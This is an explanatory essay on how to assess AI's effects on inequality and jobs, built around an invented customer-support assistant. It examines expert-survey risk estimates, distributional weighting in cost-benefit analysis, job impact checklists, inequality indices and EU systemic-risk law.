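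### Where the method breaks down

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer if the assessor ignores how the steps depend on each other. The 60% chance of reorganisation applies only if the assistant can do the skilled work. Suppose the overall chance of reorganisation is 35% and the overall chance of pay falling by $10,000 is 22%. An assessor who multiplied 50%, 35% and 22% would get about 4%, which is roughly a quarter of the correct figure and falls in a lower band. Reactor engineers would make the same mistake if they treated the failures of two pumps as independent when one flood could destroy both.

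Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for such dependencies and suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. The networks help with the arithmetic, but assessors still have to supply the conditional probabilities. An engineer can check whether two pumps are in the same basement, but it is much harder to find out how strongly one employer's decision to reorganise affects the next employer's.

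Feedback loops are worse, because a straight chain can't represent them. Lower pay could drive experienced support workers out of the occupation. Customers would then get worse service from people, so employers would give more work to the assistant, and pay would fall again. Suppose the first round costs each worker $4,000 a year, and each round causes another that is 60% as large. The total is:

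$4,000 + $2,400 + $1,440 + … = $4,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $10,000

An assessor who counted only the first round of the feedback loop would estimate a loss of $1.6 billion a year for the 400,000 workers, when the true loss is $4 billion. If each round were 80% as large as the one before, each worker would eventually lose $20,000. The estimate depends heavily on the ratio between rounds, which nobody has measured. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest mapping feedback loops, but their simplified formula has no term for one, and an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain one. The assessor would have to redraw the network for each period or build a simulation.

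The 15% may also look more exact than it is. If all three estimates are twice as high as they should be, the real probability is under 2%, and longer chains can compound such errors further. Longer chains can also make a harm look unlikely just because the assessor has described it in detail, since each added step multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, while other routes to the same harm are left out. For example, pay could fall without any reorganisation if employers threatened to buy the assistant. The 15% covers only one pathway, so the probability of the harm itself could be much higher.

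Recording a band makes the estimate look less exact, but eight of the nine likelihood levels cover events with less than a 1 in 10 chance. This is sensible for disasters such as an engineered plague, where it matters whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. But gradual economic harms are often fairly likely, and a 12% chance and a 48% chance of lower pay would both fall in the top band.

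The loss could also disappear from the summary. For each group of aspects, the report card shows only the highest risk level the assessor found. If the assistant's skill with bills could also help criminals drain bank accounts, that scenario might well set the level for the whole group. The report card then sorts scenarios under six broad headings. The closest to lower pay is "economic system unraveling", which is too strong a term for harm to one occupation. The full log would still include the harm to support workers, but a busy executive may not read it.

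Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People are bad at telling very small probabilities apart, and ready-made examples may stop assessors from imagining stranger possibilities. Two competent teams may reach different results, and nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise. The accompanying workbook was an early version, still in its first user tests, so there was little evidence on how consistently people use it.

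### Asking 272 specialists

An assessor could instead rely on the judgement of a large panel of experts. In a Delphi study, the experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round they see one another's answers and reasons, and may change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent colleague, and the written reasons help to separate real disagreements from misunderstandings of the question.

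Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The researchers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form or joined through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 272 panelists came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

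Each expert estimated the severity of the risks they said they knew about, out of the 24 in the MIT repository's classification. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert might give 20 points to "minor", 50 to "substantial", 25 to "severe" and 5 to "catastrophic". They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no additional precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

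The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. Three of them give an idea of how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
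| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The average for power centralization was 18%. Pragmatic mitigations reduced the expected severity of every risk, but five still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

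| Risk | Panel members with relevant expertise | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 7% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 51 | Between 5% and 10% |

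The range for devaluation follows from the other results, since all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only the first five in the table stayed above 10%.

Mitigation reduced the figure for power centralization by 7 percentage points and the figure for dangerous capabilities by about 10. Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high initial ratings had more room to fall, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that dangerous capabilities are easier to control. They also kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined a new labour law while another imagined better software testing.

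In the written comments, one expert considered customer-support workers and other routine office staff very vulnerable, because AI can take over their tasks quickly and they have little bargaining power. The same expert thought inequality posed little risk to the companies developing the most advanced models. Another expert argued that chatbot makers shouldn't be responsible for protecting call-centre workers, because call-centre operators decide whether to replace or retrain them. But an operator may feel it has little choice if its competitors have all cut their costs.

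### What counts as a catastrophe

On this scale, an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment could mean something much milder than the social collapse that the word suggests. If two million workers each lost $10,000 a year for five years, they would lose $100 billion in total, enough to count as a catastrophe. That is five times as many people as in the invented example, but a small fraction of the world's more than 3 billion workers. Treating their loss as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. The loss would be terrible for many of them, but most people wouldn't put the two in the same category.

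Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after piloting the survey with six experts, because some AI risks may already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fit neither level. The hypothetical support workers' loss of $20 billion over five years falls in this gap. One panel member asked which level to choose for such a loss, and two experts who agreed completely about the future could easily have chosen different ones.

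Another panel member objected that the scale counts losses but not gains. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. The expert pointed out that this would be a catastrophe on the scale even if society were flourishing. I think the loss would still matter, since the engineers would have mortgages to pay, but the 11% may include futures in which most people are better off.

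The scale has no separate column for jobs or pay. Besides the three areas in the table above, it covers infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, civil rights and privacy. An expert can enter lost pay under financial loss, but there is no obvious column for the harm to a translator whose colleagues no longer respect her work. When rating the devaluation of human effort, one expert cited deaths in crashes involving self-driving features, reasoning that these features devalue a driver's attention. This is an odd reading of the risk, but experts can end up with such readings when a scale has a column for deaths and none for lost recognition.

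The survey's instructions make the averages harder still to interpret. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, which reproduces the survey's question and scale, experts who foresaw several types of harm had to use the level of the most severe one. For inequality, one expert may therefore have been thinking about lost wages, another about riots, and a third about a dictator brought to power by the riots. The 11% combines all of these, so an assessor can't use it as the probability of lost wages.

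### Whose opinions the numbers represent

The panel wasn't a random sample of people who understand AI. About four in five of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and 68% of the panel were men. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than colleagues who ignore the invitation. Letting experts choose their own topics may have added to this bias, because someone who has spent ten years studying inequality probably thinks it's important. But asking everyone to rate every topic would have meant asking specialists in cyberattacks about wages, which they may know very little about.

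Some figures are based on few people. Only 34 members claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. For power centralization, where 80 members claimed expertise, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 25%. This interval shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't account for errors they might all share.

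An average can also hide disagreement. If one expert in five puts the chance of catastrophe at 47% and the other four put it at 2%, the average is 11%, although none of them believes the chance is close to 11%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes, which is where the catastrophe figures come from. An assessor should look at the whole spread of answers, because a company might reasonably prepare for a 47% chance even if most experts consider it far too high.

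MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. These probabilities are averages of opinions, but "carry" makes them sound like properties of the risks. The paper is worded more carefully and notes that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

### How far to trust expert forecasts

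A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. A weather forecaster quickly learns whether she is well calibrated, because she makes a new forecast every day. But the Delphi panel made its estimates for a single five-year period, and most of the events would be the first of their kind.

The panel's estimates can still be partly checked in 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. But the risks overlap, so one disaster could count under several of them. They may also share causes, so that several catastrophes happen together or none do. If 2030 passes without any, the estimates will look rather high, but that alone won't prove them wrong.

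Until then, the best available comparison is with other forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasting in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists, so its figures may be too high. But the comparison doesn't show which group is right, since the outcomes are still unknown. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so, and their skill may not carry over to a technology that changes so fast.

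Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi figures. Much of the difference could come from the definitions, because one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study set it at 1 million deaths or a large financial loss. Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with forecasts on a website that asked whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They concluded that their panel's estimates were consistent with those from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is weak support for the estimates, since an order of magnitude either side of 11% covers everything from about 1% to certainty.

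For some decisions, an error of that size wouldn't matter. Saeri and colleagues argue that many industries would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. If the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks were ten times too high, the chance would still be over 1% in five years, or about 1 in 500 a year. No regulator would license a reactor with that yearly chance of killing a million people. The argument is weaker for inequality, because the catastrophe might be a $100 billion loss of pay, and societies accept losses of that size in every recession. Whether the chance is 1% or 11% therefore matters a great deal for inequality, and the study's estimates aren't accurate enough to show which is right.

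An assessor could get more useful answers by asking experts about single steps on a pathway. "What share of large retailers will let AI settle disputed bills by next December?" is much easier to answer and check than "Will inequality cause a catastrophe by 2030?", which is very hard, and the answer will be known in about a year. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly suggest testing assessors' accuracy against observable events. The vendor could put such questions to support managers, union officials and labour economists, score their answers, and give more weight next time to those who did well. It would take several years to find out who is good at this, and the assistant would pass 400 million conversations a month long before then.

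## Measuring who gains and who loses

Adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide the fall in support workers' pay, even if the assessor has estimated it accurately. Suppose the invented assistant is a commercial success. The 400,000 support workers lose a combined $4 billion a year, while customers gain $3 billion from lower prices and shareholders gain $2 billion in profits. The total is a net gain of $1 billion a year.

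This total shows that the winners could compensate the workers in full and still have $1 billion left, so the assistant passes what economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay the workers, and in this example none of them do. Each worker ends up $10,000 a year poorer. If 100 million customers share the $3 billion, each saves $30, which most would probably never notice.

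An assessor can keep the workers' loss visible by giving more weight to each dollar that poorer people gain or lose, reporting gains and losses separately, or measuring how unequally they are distributed.

### Weighting a dollar by who receives it

A cost-benefit analysis converts the effects of a decision into money and adds them up. Fagan, Gong and Ulmer (2026), in *AI for the People*, propose a four-step assessment of AI risks that begins by listing them and ends by including them in such an analysis. Normally a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. In an equity-weighted analysis, the analyst first multiplies each person's gain or loss by a weight:

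weight = (reference income / person's income)^ε

The reference income is often the national median, and anyone who earns that amount has a weight of 1. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If ε is 0, a dollar counts equally for everyone. If ε is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and if ε is 2, it counts four times as much.

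Suppose the support workers earned $40,000 each before the assistant arrived and earn $30,000 now. The customers earn $60,000 and the shareholders $240,000. With a reference income of $60,000 and ε = 1.4, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Income | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support workers | $30,000 | −$4.0 billion | 2.64 | −$10.6 billion |
| Customers | $60,000 | +$3.0 billion | 1.00 | +$3.0 billion |
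| Shareholders | $240,000 | +$2.0 billion | 0.14 | +$0.3 billion |
| Total | | +$1.0 billion | | −$7.3 billion |

The gain of $1 billion becomes a loss of about $7.3 billion, in units worth as much as a dollar is to someone with an income of $60,000. The loss is $4.5 billion if ε is 1 and $12.9 billion if ε is 2. The total turns negative once ε exceeds about 0.19, where a dollar is worth only 14% more to a worker than to a customer. Anyone who thinks money matters even moderately more to poorer people would therefore get a negative total.

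The formula is only approximate for losses this large, because it assumes that a person's income hardly changes. A worker's weight is 1.76 on her old pay and 2.64 on her new pay. Using the old pay throughout gives a loss of $3.8 billion, and recalculating the weight for every dollar she loses gives $5.3 billion. All of these results are negative, but the assessor should state which income the weight is based on. A fixed weight also gives the same total for 400,000 people losing $10,000 each as for 40 million people on the same income losing $100 each, although only a $10,000 loss is likely to make someone lose their home.

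### What governments recommend

The US government briefly encouraged this method. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The new version offered the formula above with an ε of 1.4, using the median income of each affected group and the US median income as the reference.

The April draft of this guide proposed the first changes since 2003. The final version kept the draft's recommendations on weighting, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but agencies didn't have to follow them. National Law Review reported that agencies could choose whether to address distribution in numbers or in words.

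The new guidance lasted little more than a year. The White House's executive order of 31 January, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required OMB's director to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which he did in February. In April the director also withdrew the companion guide for federal programmes, which used the same weights, and restored its 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

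US agencies can still look at who gains and loses. Two earlier executive orders directed agencies to consider "distributive impacts", and the 2003 Circular also covered them, according to a text on the American Economic Association's website. An agency studying a rule on AI in call centres could therefore report the workers' $4 billion on a separate line, but it no longer has an official formula for weighting it.

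British guidance has moved slightly the other way. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the UK government's manual for comparing policies and projects, includes distributional effects in its definition of social value. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes its "stronger steer" to examine these effects and use weights where relevant. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* says the reform changes emphasis and application but leaves the underlying analysis much the same. The 2022 edition suggested an ε of 1.3, which would put the invented assistant's weighted loss at about $6.5 billion.

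All these guides are for public bodies. A private vendor deciding whether to release the assistant may use any weights it likes, or none.

### Are the weights fair?

Supporters of distributional weights argue that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis measures dollars when it should measure welfare. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that with suitable weights, a recorded dollar would represent the same amount of welfare whoever received it. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, says much modern analysis has an empirical flaw because it doesn't account for differences in what a dollar is worth to different people. Leaving out the weights is also a decision about values, because it amounts to setting ε at 0.

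Governments already use ε to discount future benefits. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, British officials reduce the value of future benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, partly because they expect people to be richer in future and so to get less from an extra pound. An official who accepts this reasoning for people in 2050 needs a reason to reject it for rich and poor people today. But the guidance also says that the evidence supports a range of values for ε, so accepting the principle doesn't settle the size of the weights.

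The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023) objected to the draft Circular, warning that the weights would hide a value judgment in the numbers while making the result look scientific to policymakers. It also thought that printing weighted and unweighted totals together could confuse the public. The first concern is serious, because someone who reads only "a loss of $7.3 billion" can't tell how much of it comes from the data and how much from the choice of ε. The second is less convincing if the analyst also prints each group's gains and losses, since most readers can follow a table with three rows.

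Economists also object that regulation is a wasteful way to help poorer people. With ε at 1.4, a rule that cost the shareholders $18 for every $1 it gave the support workers would count as an improvement. Almost any tax and benefit system could transfer that dollar at a lower cost. On this view, the government should allow whatever makes the total largest, then use taxes to share it out.

This is a good argument against blocking the assistant if the workers will get the money. It is much weaker if they won't, and the vendor's assessor cannot raise taxes. She could estimate how much of the loss existing unemployment benefits, retraining or wage insurance would cover, and include only the rest in the weighted calculation. If a government scheme replaced $6,000 of each worker's $10,000, for example, she would count the workers' remaining loss of $1.6 billion and add the taxpayers' cost of $2.4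 billion as a separate row.

A weighted analysis also needs data that a software company may not have. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines the 2023 Circular and finds that problems with modelling and data remain. The vendor knows what its customers buy but probably not what they earn, and its shareholders may include a pension fund for retired call-centre staff. Group averages also hide differences between households. A support worker with three children and no savings gets the same weight as a colleague on the same pay whose husband is a surgeon.

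### Signals that don't cancel out

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, rejects a single total. Its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) includes a Job Impact Assessment Tool that lists 10 signs that a system could spread prosperity and 18 signs that the system could harm it. The first list includes new paid tasks, better jobs and access to work for people who lack it. The risks include a less predictable schedule, less independence at work, and software that predicts the lowest wage someone will accept.

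The tool covers harms from a system that works as intended. Partnership on AI distinguishes these harms from the faults and misuse that a red team looks for.

Using the tool takes three steps. The assessor goes through all 28 signals, looks at who would receive each benefit or harm, and repeats the process for the industries that supply the product or depend on it. Partnership on AI's *Apply the Job Impact Assessment Tool* instructs assessors to mark a signal as present unless its likelihood is zero. For the invented assistant, the signals might include these:

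| Signal | Type | Evidence in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Large, widely shared benefits | Opportunity | Customers save $3 billion a year |
| Higher productivity for workers | Opportunity | The assistant could help newer workers answer questions faster |
| Loss of a job's core tasks | Risk | The assistant untangles disputed bills |
| Tasks moved to lower- or higher-skilled jobs | Risk | The work left for people needs less skill |
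| Greater market concentration | Risk | Most retailers could come to depend on one supplier |
| Training data taken without consent or payment | Risk | The vendor may have used recordings of support calls |
| Fewer chances to learn from colleagues | Risk | Employers hire fewer beginners for veterans to train |

Some signals count only under certain conditions. The assessor shouldn't count higher productivity as an opportunity if it comes mainly from making people work harder. Partnership on AI suggests paying attention to the loss of core tasks when a system eliminates more than 10% of a job, with each task weighted by its importance to the final product. If disputed bills took up 8% of a support worker's day but accounted for 30% of the value of her work, an assistant that took them over would be well above the threshold.

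Automated support can also move work from paid staff to customers. A customer who spends 20 minutes rephrasing a question to get a useful answer from a chatbot is doing part of what a support worker used to do. An assessor who counts only lower prices would therefore overstate how much customers gain.

Once the signals are listed, the most important difference from cost-benefit analysis is that Partnership on AI opposes the concept of a "net benefit", because benefits and harms usually go to different people. The customers' $3 billion, however large, doesn't offset the workers' loss. The company should instead develop a response to every risk, starting with the most severe. It might remove the risk, reduce it or compensate the people affected. If no response would work, the company has a strong reason to change its plans. Where two groups' interests conflict, the assessor should give more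 consideration to the group with less power over the decision.

This approach makes it much harder to overlook the workers' losses in a total, but companies still have to decide how much harm a benefit can justify. Partnership on AI calls this a political question and suggests calculating how much consumers gain per job lost. It cites American tariffs on tyres that cost consumers about $900,000 for each job saved, which few people would consider worthwhile. Customers of the invented assistant gain $7,500 for each support worker who loses $10,000. Adding the shareholders' profits raises the gain to $12,500. The case for protecting these workers is therefore far stronger than it was for the tyre makers, though the ratio alone isn't enough to decide whether to protect them.

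The checklist counts any likelihood above zero, so a scheduling app for a dental practice could easily trigger several of the same risk signals as the assistant. An assessor can use the signals to decide what to investigate but can't compare two products by counting their signals. Partnership on AI presents the signals as early indicators and expects a deeper analysis to establish how large the effects are.

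The tool also focuses on demand for people's labour. It builds on *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021), which compares how much demand for work a system creates and displaces, including the extra demand that comes from a richer society. If customers spend their $3 billion in restaurants, for instance, restaurants will hire more waiters. That helps waiters but may do little for a support worker who can't stand for eight hours. The assessor therefore has to examine demand group by group. The current version leaves out redistribution, such as a universal basic income.

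There is little evidence of the tool's use. Partnership on AI drew on two years of research and the advice of frontline workers, but it released the guidelines in June 2023 as a first version and invited others to test them. It describes the recommended practices as preliminary and based partly on theories that nobody has yet applied. It planned workshops, a library of use cases and "limited implementation collaborations", but these plans don't show whether two assessors would mark the same signals or whether the signals predict changes in pay. Partnership on AI also says the AI community had no established practice for assessing effects on inequality or job quality, so there was little to compare the tool with.

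### Lorenz curves and the Gini index

Economists have standard measures of how unequally income is spread. To draw a Lorenz curve, an analyst lines people up from poorest to richest and plots the share of total income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. If everyone earns the same, the poorest 20% get 20% of the income and the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve sags below the diagonal. The Gini index summarises the gap:

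Gini = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

A hypothetical street has one support worker with an income of $40,000, three customers with $60,000 each and one shareholder with $240,000. Its Gini index is about 0.35. If the assistant shifts $10,000 of income from the worker to the shareholder, the index rises to 0.38, and the share of income going to the poorest fifth, here the worker, falls from 8.7% to 6.5%.

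This change would barely show in a country's inequality statistics. Suppose total income is $10 trillion, and the support workers' whole $4 billion goes from the lower middle of the distribution to people near the top. The national Gini index would rise by only about 0.0005, less than the usual error in measuring it. An assessor who waited for the national figure to move would conclude that the assistant had no effect on inequality. The index also doesn't track which people have which incomes. If a support worker and a warehouse worker swapped incomes, one of them would be worse off, but the index would stay the same.

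An assessor can apply the same idea to harm instead of income. In the earlier example, one in ten of the assistant's conversations was with a customer writing in a second language, and those conversations accounted for 55% of the expected harm. With only two groups, the Gini index is the difference between these shares, 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. It would fall if the vendor improved the assistant's answers in other languages. The index measures inequality between customers if each customer has about the same number of conversations.

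### What two indices of AI harm measure

Two recent studies apply Lorenz curves and Gini indices to databases of AI incidents. Their calculations don't measure inequality among people, although a reader could easily take both studies' term "concentration" to mean that.

*AI Harmonics* uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public database of harms from AI and algorithms. Each annotation links an incident to a type of harm and to one of nine groups of people or organisations. The nine groups also have a ranking by severity, which runs from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5) to the general public (9). For each type of harm, the method finds what share of annotations involved each group and draws a modified Lorenz curve, with the severity rank in place of cumulative income. The index, called AIH, is the area under this curve. It reduces to a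 simple formula:

AIH = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms had the highest score, 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Autonomy harms scored 0.53, and financial and business harms came last at 0.51. A score of 0.85 corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2, so most incidents in that category affected governments or the general public, the two highest-ranked groups.

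AIH is therefore an average severity rank. A harm that fell only on artists would be about as concentrated as a harm can be, but it would score only 0.06. A harm that fell only on the general public would score 0.94. A harm that fell only on workers would score 0.50, the same as one spread evenly over all nine groups. The index also does not account for how many people each incident hurt or what they earned.

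The results depend heavily on how the groups are ranked. *AI Harmonics* describes its own ranking as illustrative and lets users choose another. In its tests, up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups hardly changed the order of the harms, and political and economic harms stayed on top even when 80% of the annotations were randomly removed. But people may disagree about much more than the order of neighbouring groups. Across all possible rankings, the score for political and economic harms could range from 0.13 to 0.86. If someone reversed the whole ranking because they thought artists and other small groups most needed protection, political harms would move from first place to last.

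The method is still useful where nobody can put a price on a harm, because it needs only a ranking. A city council could ask residents which groups it should worry about most, then see which incidents tend to hurt those groups. The results would reflect the residents' priorities as much as the incidents, which is acceptable if the council discloses it.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, use a different database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Their June 2026 copy has 1,498 incidents. Each incident has severity ratings for ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm within each type. Only 24 incidents, under 2%, belong mainly to the tracker's category of socioeconomic and environmental harms.

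A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once. For every selection of rows from a table, the analyst calculates its share of the rows and its share of each column's total. These shares are the coordinates of a point, and the zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. For a single column, it is the area between the Lorenz curve and its mirror image. A larger zonoid means the quantities are spread more unequally across the rows.

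In this study, the table's rows are the five positive severity levels, its columns are the direct, indirect and inferred ratings, and each cell contains a number of incidents. The resulting indices therefore measure whether incidents are concentrated at one severity level, whichever level that is. The table below compares one of these indices, the relative distance-Gini, with a version of AIH in which a higher score means more severe direct harm.

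| Type of harm | Severity score for direct harm | Concentration across severity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Environmental harm ranks highest for concentration and lowest for severity because nearly every incident has the lowest positive rating for it. If all 1,498 incidents had this rating in all three columns, the concentration index would be 0.462, almost exactly the reported figure. It would also be 0.462 if they all had the highest rating. Malicious content has the lowest concentration because its ratings are more spread out, with more incidents at the serious levels.

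Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't by itself indicate more severe harm, more frequent harm or more people affected. They still suggest that the types of harm with the highest values may deserve closer attention in setting priorities. That is hard to accept for environmental harm, which tops the list because the raters so rarely found any serious damage. The mathematics could be more useful if each row were a person and the columns were changes in pay, working hours and job security. The same zonoid would then measure how unequally a product's effects fell on people, but no incident database has the data for this.

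### Recognition and leverage have no price

Suppose the assistant's shareholders and customers agreed to pay every support worker $10,000 a year, fully replacing the money the workers lost. The weighted total would be positive, and the Lorenz curve would show no loss at the bottom. But the loss of individual value also includes lost recognition and leverage, which the payment might not restore.

Workers often take pride in their main tasks, and Partnership on AI notes that some see them as an important part of who they are. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly links job loss to the loss of dignity and status as well as income. A support worker who used to solve problems no one else could might take the $10,000 and still feel that she had become a charity case. An economist could ask how much she would pay to regain her old status, but her answer would depend on how much money she has.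 Equity weights could correct for her income, but they couldn't help if she found the question insulting and refused to name a figure.

Leverage is slightly easier to assess, because it has visible signs. NZCTU's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025), a guide from New Zealand's trade union federation, includes a checklist that rates risks on five levels, from "no risk" to "critical risk". It covers whether a system would damage workers' ability to organise, increase surveillance or reduce human contact in the job. Support workers could fill in a checklist like this before a system is released, and the assessor could report their ratings next to the dollar figures without combining the two. A "critical" rating for the ability to organise would be a warning even if nobody's pay had changed yet.

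The annual payment could itself weaken the workers' position. A worker who earns $40,000 because her employer needs her skill can threaten to leave. If her wage is $30,000 and the other $10,000 comes from people who no longer need her, those people can threaten to stop paying it.

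## Assessing effects on society rather than one system at a time

Whether support workers kept receiving a $10,000 payment would depend on taxes, elections and the decisions of rival companies, none of which an assessment of one product covers. Such an assessment also considers the invented assistant alone, although competing products would push down the same wages. Some lawmakers and researchers start from something larger, such as a market, an institution or the rights of the people affected. The starting point determines which harms an assessor looks for, and some starting points would miss the harm to the support workers.

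### Systemic risk in two European laws

Two EU laws require companies to assess systemic risk, but they describe it differently. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies this duty to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 lists four areas to examine, without giving a general definition of systemic risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; and a mixed group that includes gender-based violence, public health and the protection of children. The companies must also consider how their own designs add to these risks, especially the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

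The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Only general-purpose models can pose "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also affect the EU market significantly, through the model's reach or harm to health, safety, rights or society, and be able to spread through products that use the model.

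This definition matters because, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the older DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. They object mainly to the Act's word "specific", which they think most likely means that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose an old model and a new one both wrongly reject an extra 2% of older job applicants. If the old model screens 50 million such applicants, it wrongly rejects an extra million. But on this reading the Act wouldn't treat the bias as systemic in either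 model, because the new one is no worse. A model could also lose its systemic-risk classification when a better one appeared, even if the same employers kept using the older one.

They also find the market condition awkward for harms to dignity or democracy. They would read "market" broadly, to include the rights and laws that govern trade, and eventually drop the condition.

In practice, developers may pay most attention to the EU's Code of Practice, which they can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't among them. The Code also requires a wider search for risks, in which developers should still consider discrimination, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that many will.

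Neither law would require the vendor of the invented assistant to assess systemic risk. The assistant isn't a platform or a search engine, and the vendor uses another company's general-purpose model. That company might have duties under the AI Act, but they would concern what its model can do. Customer support isn't an ability that only the most advanced models have.

### A threshold measured in arithmetic

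The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The rule appeals to regulators because a developer can count operations before anyone uses the model. It works only if the number of operations is a fair guide to the model's capabilities.

Recent evidence from Anthropic weakens that assumption. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them with considerably fewer. A forum user, backslashN (2026), says in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later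 stages of training, and thinks the figures are bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring computing power.

The figures suggest how a Claude model could fall below the EU threshold, though they don't show that any has, since 10²⁶ is ten times that threshold. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. Three years from now, a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first.

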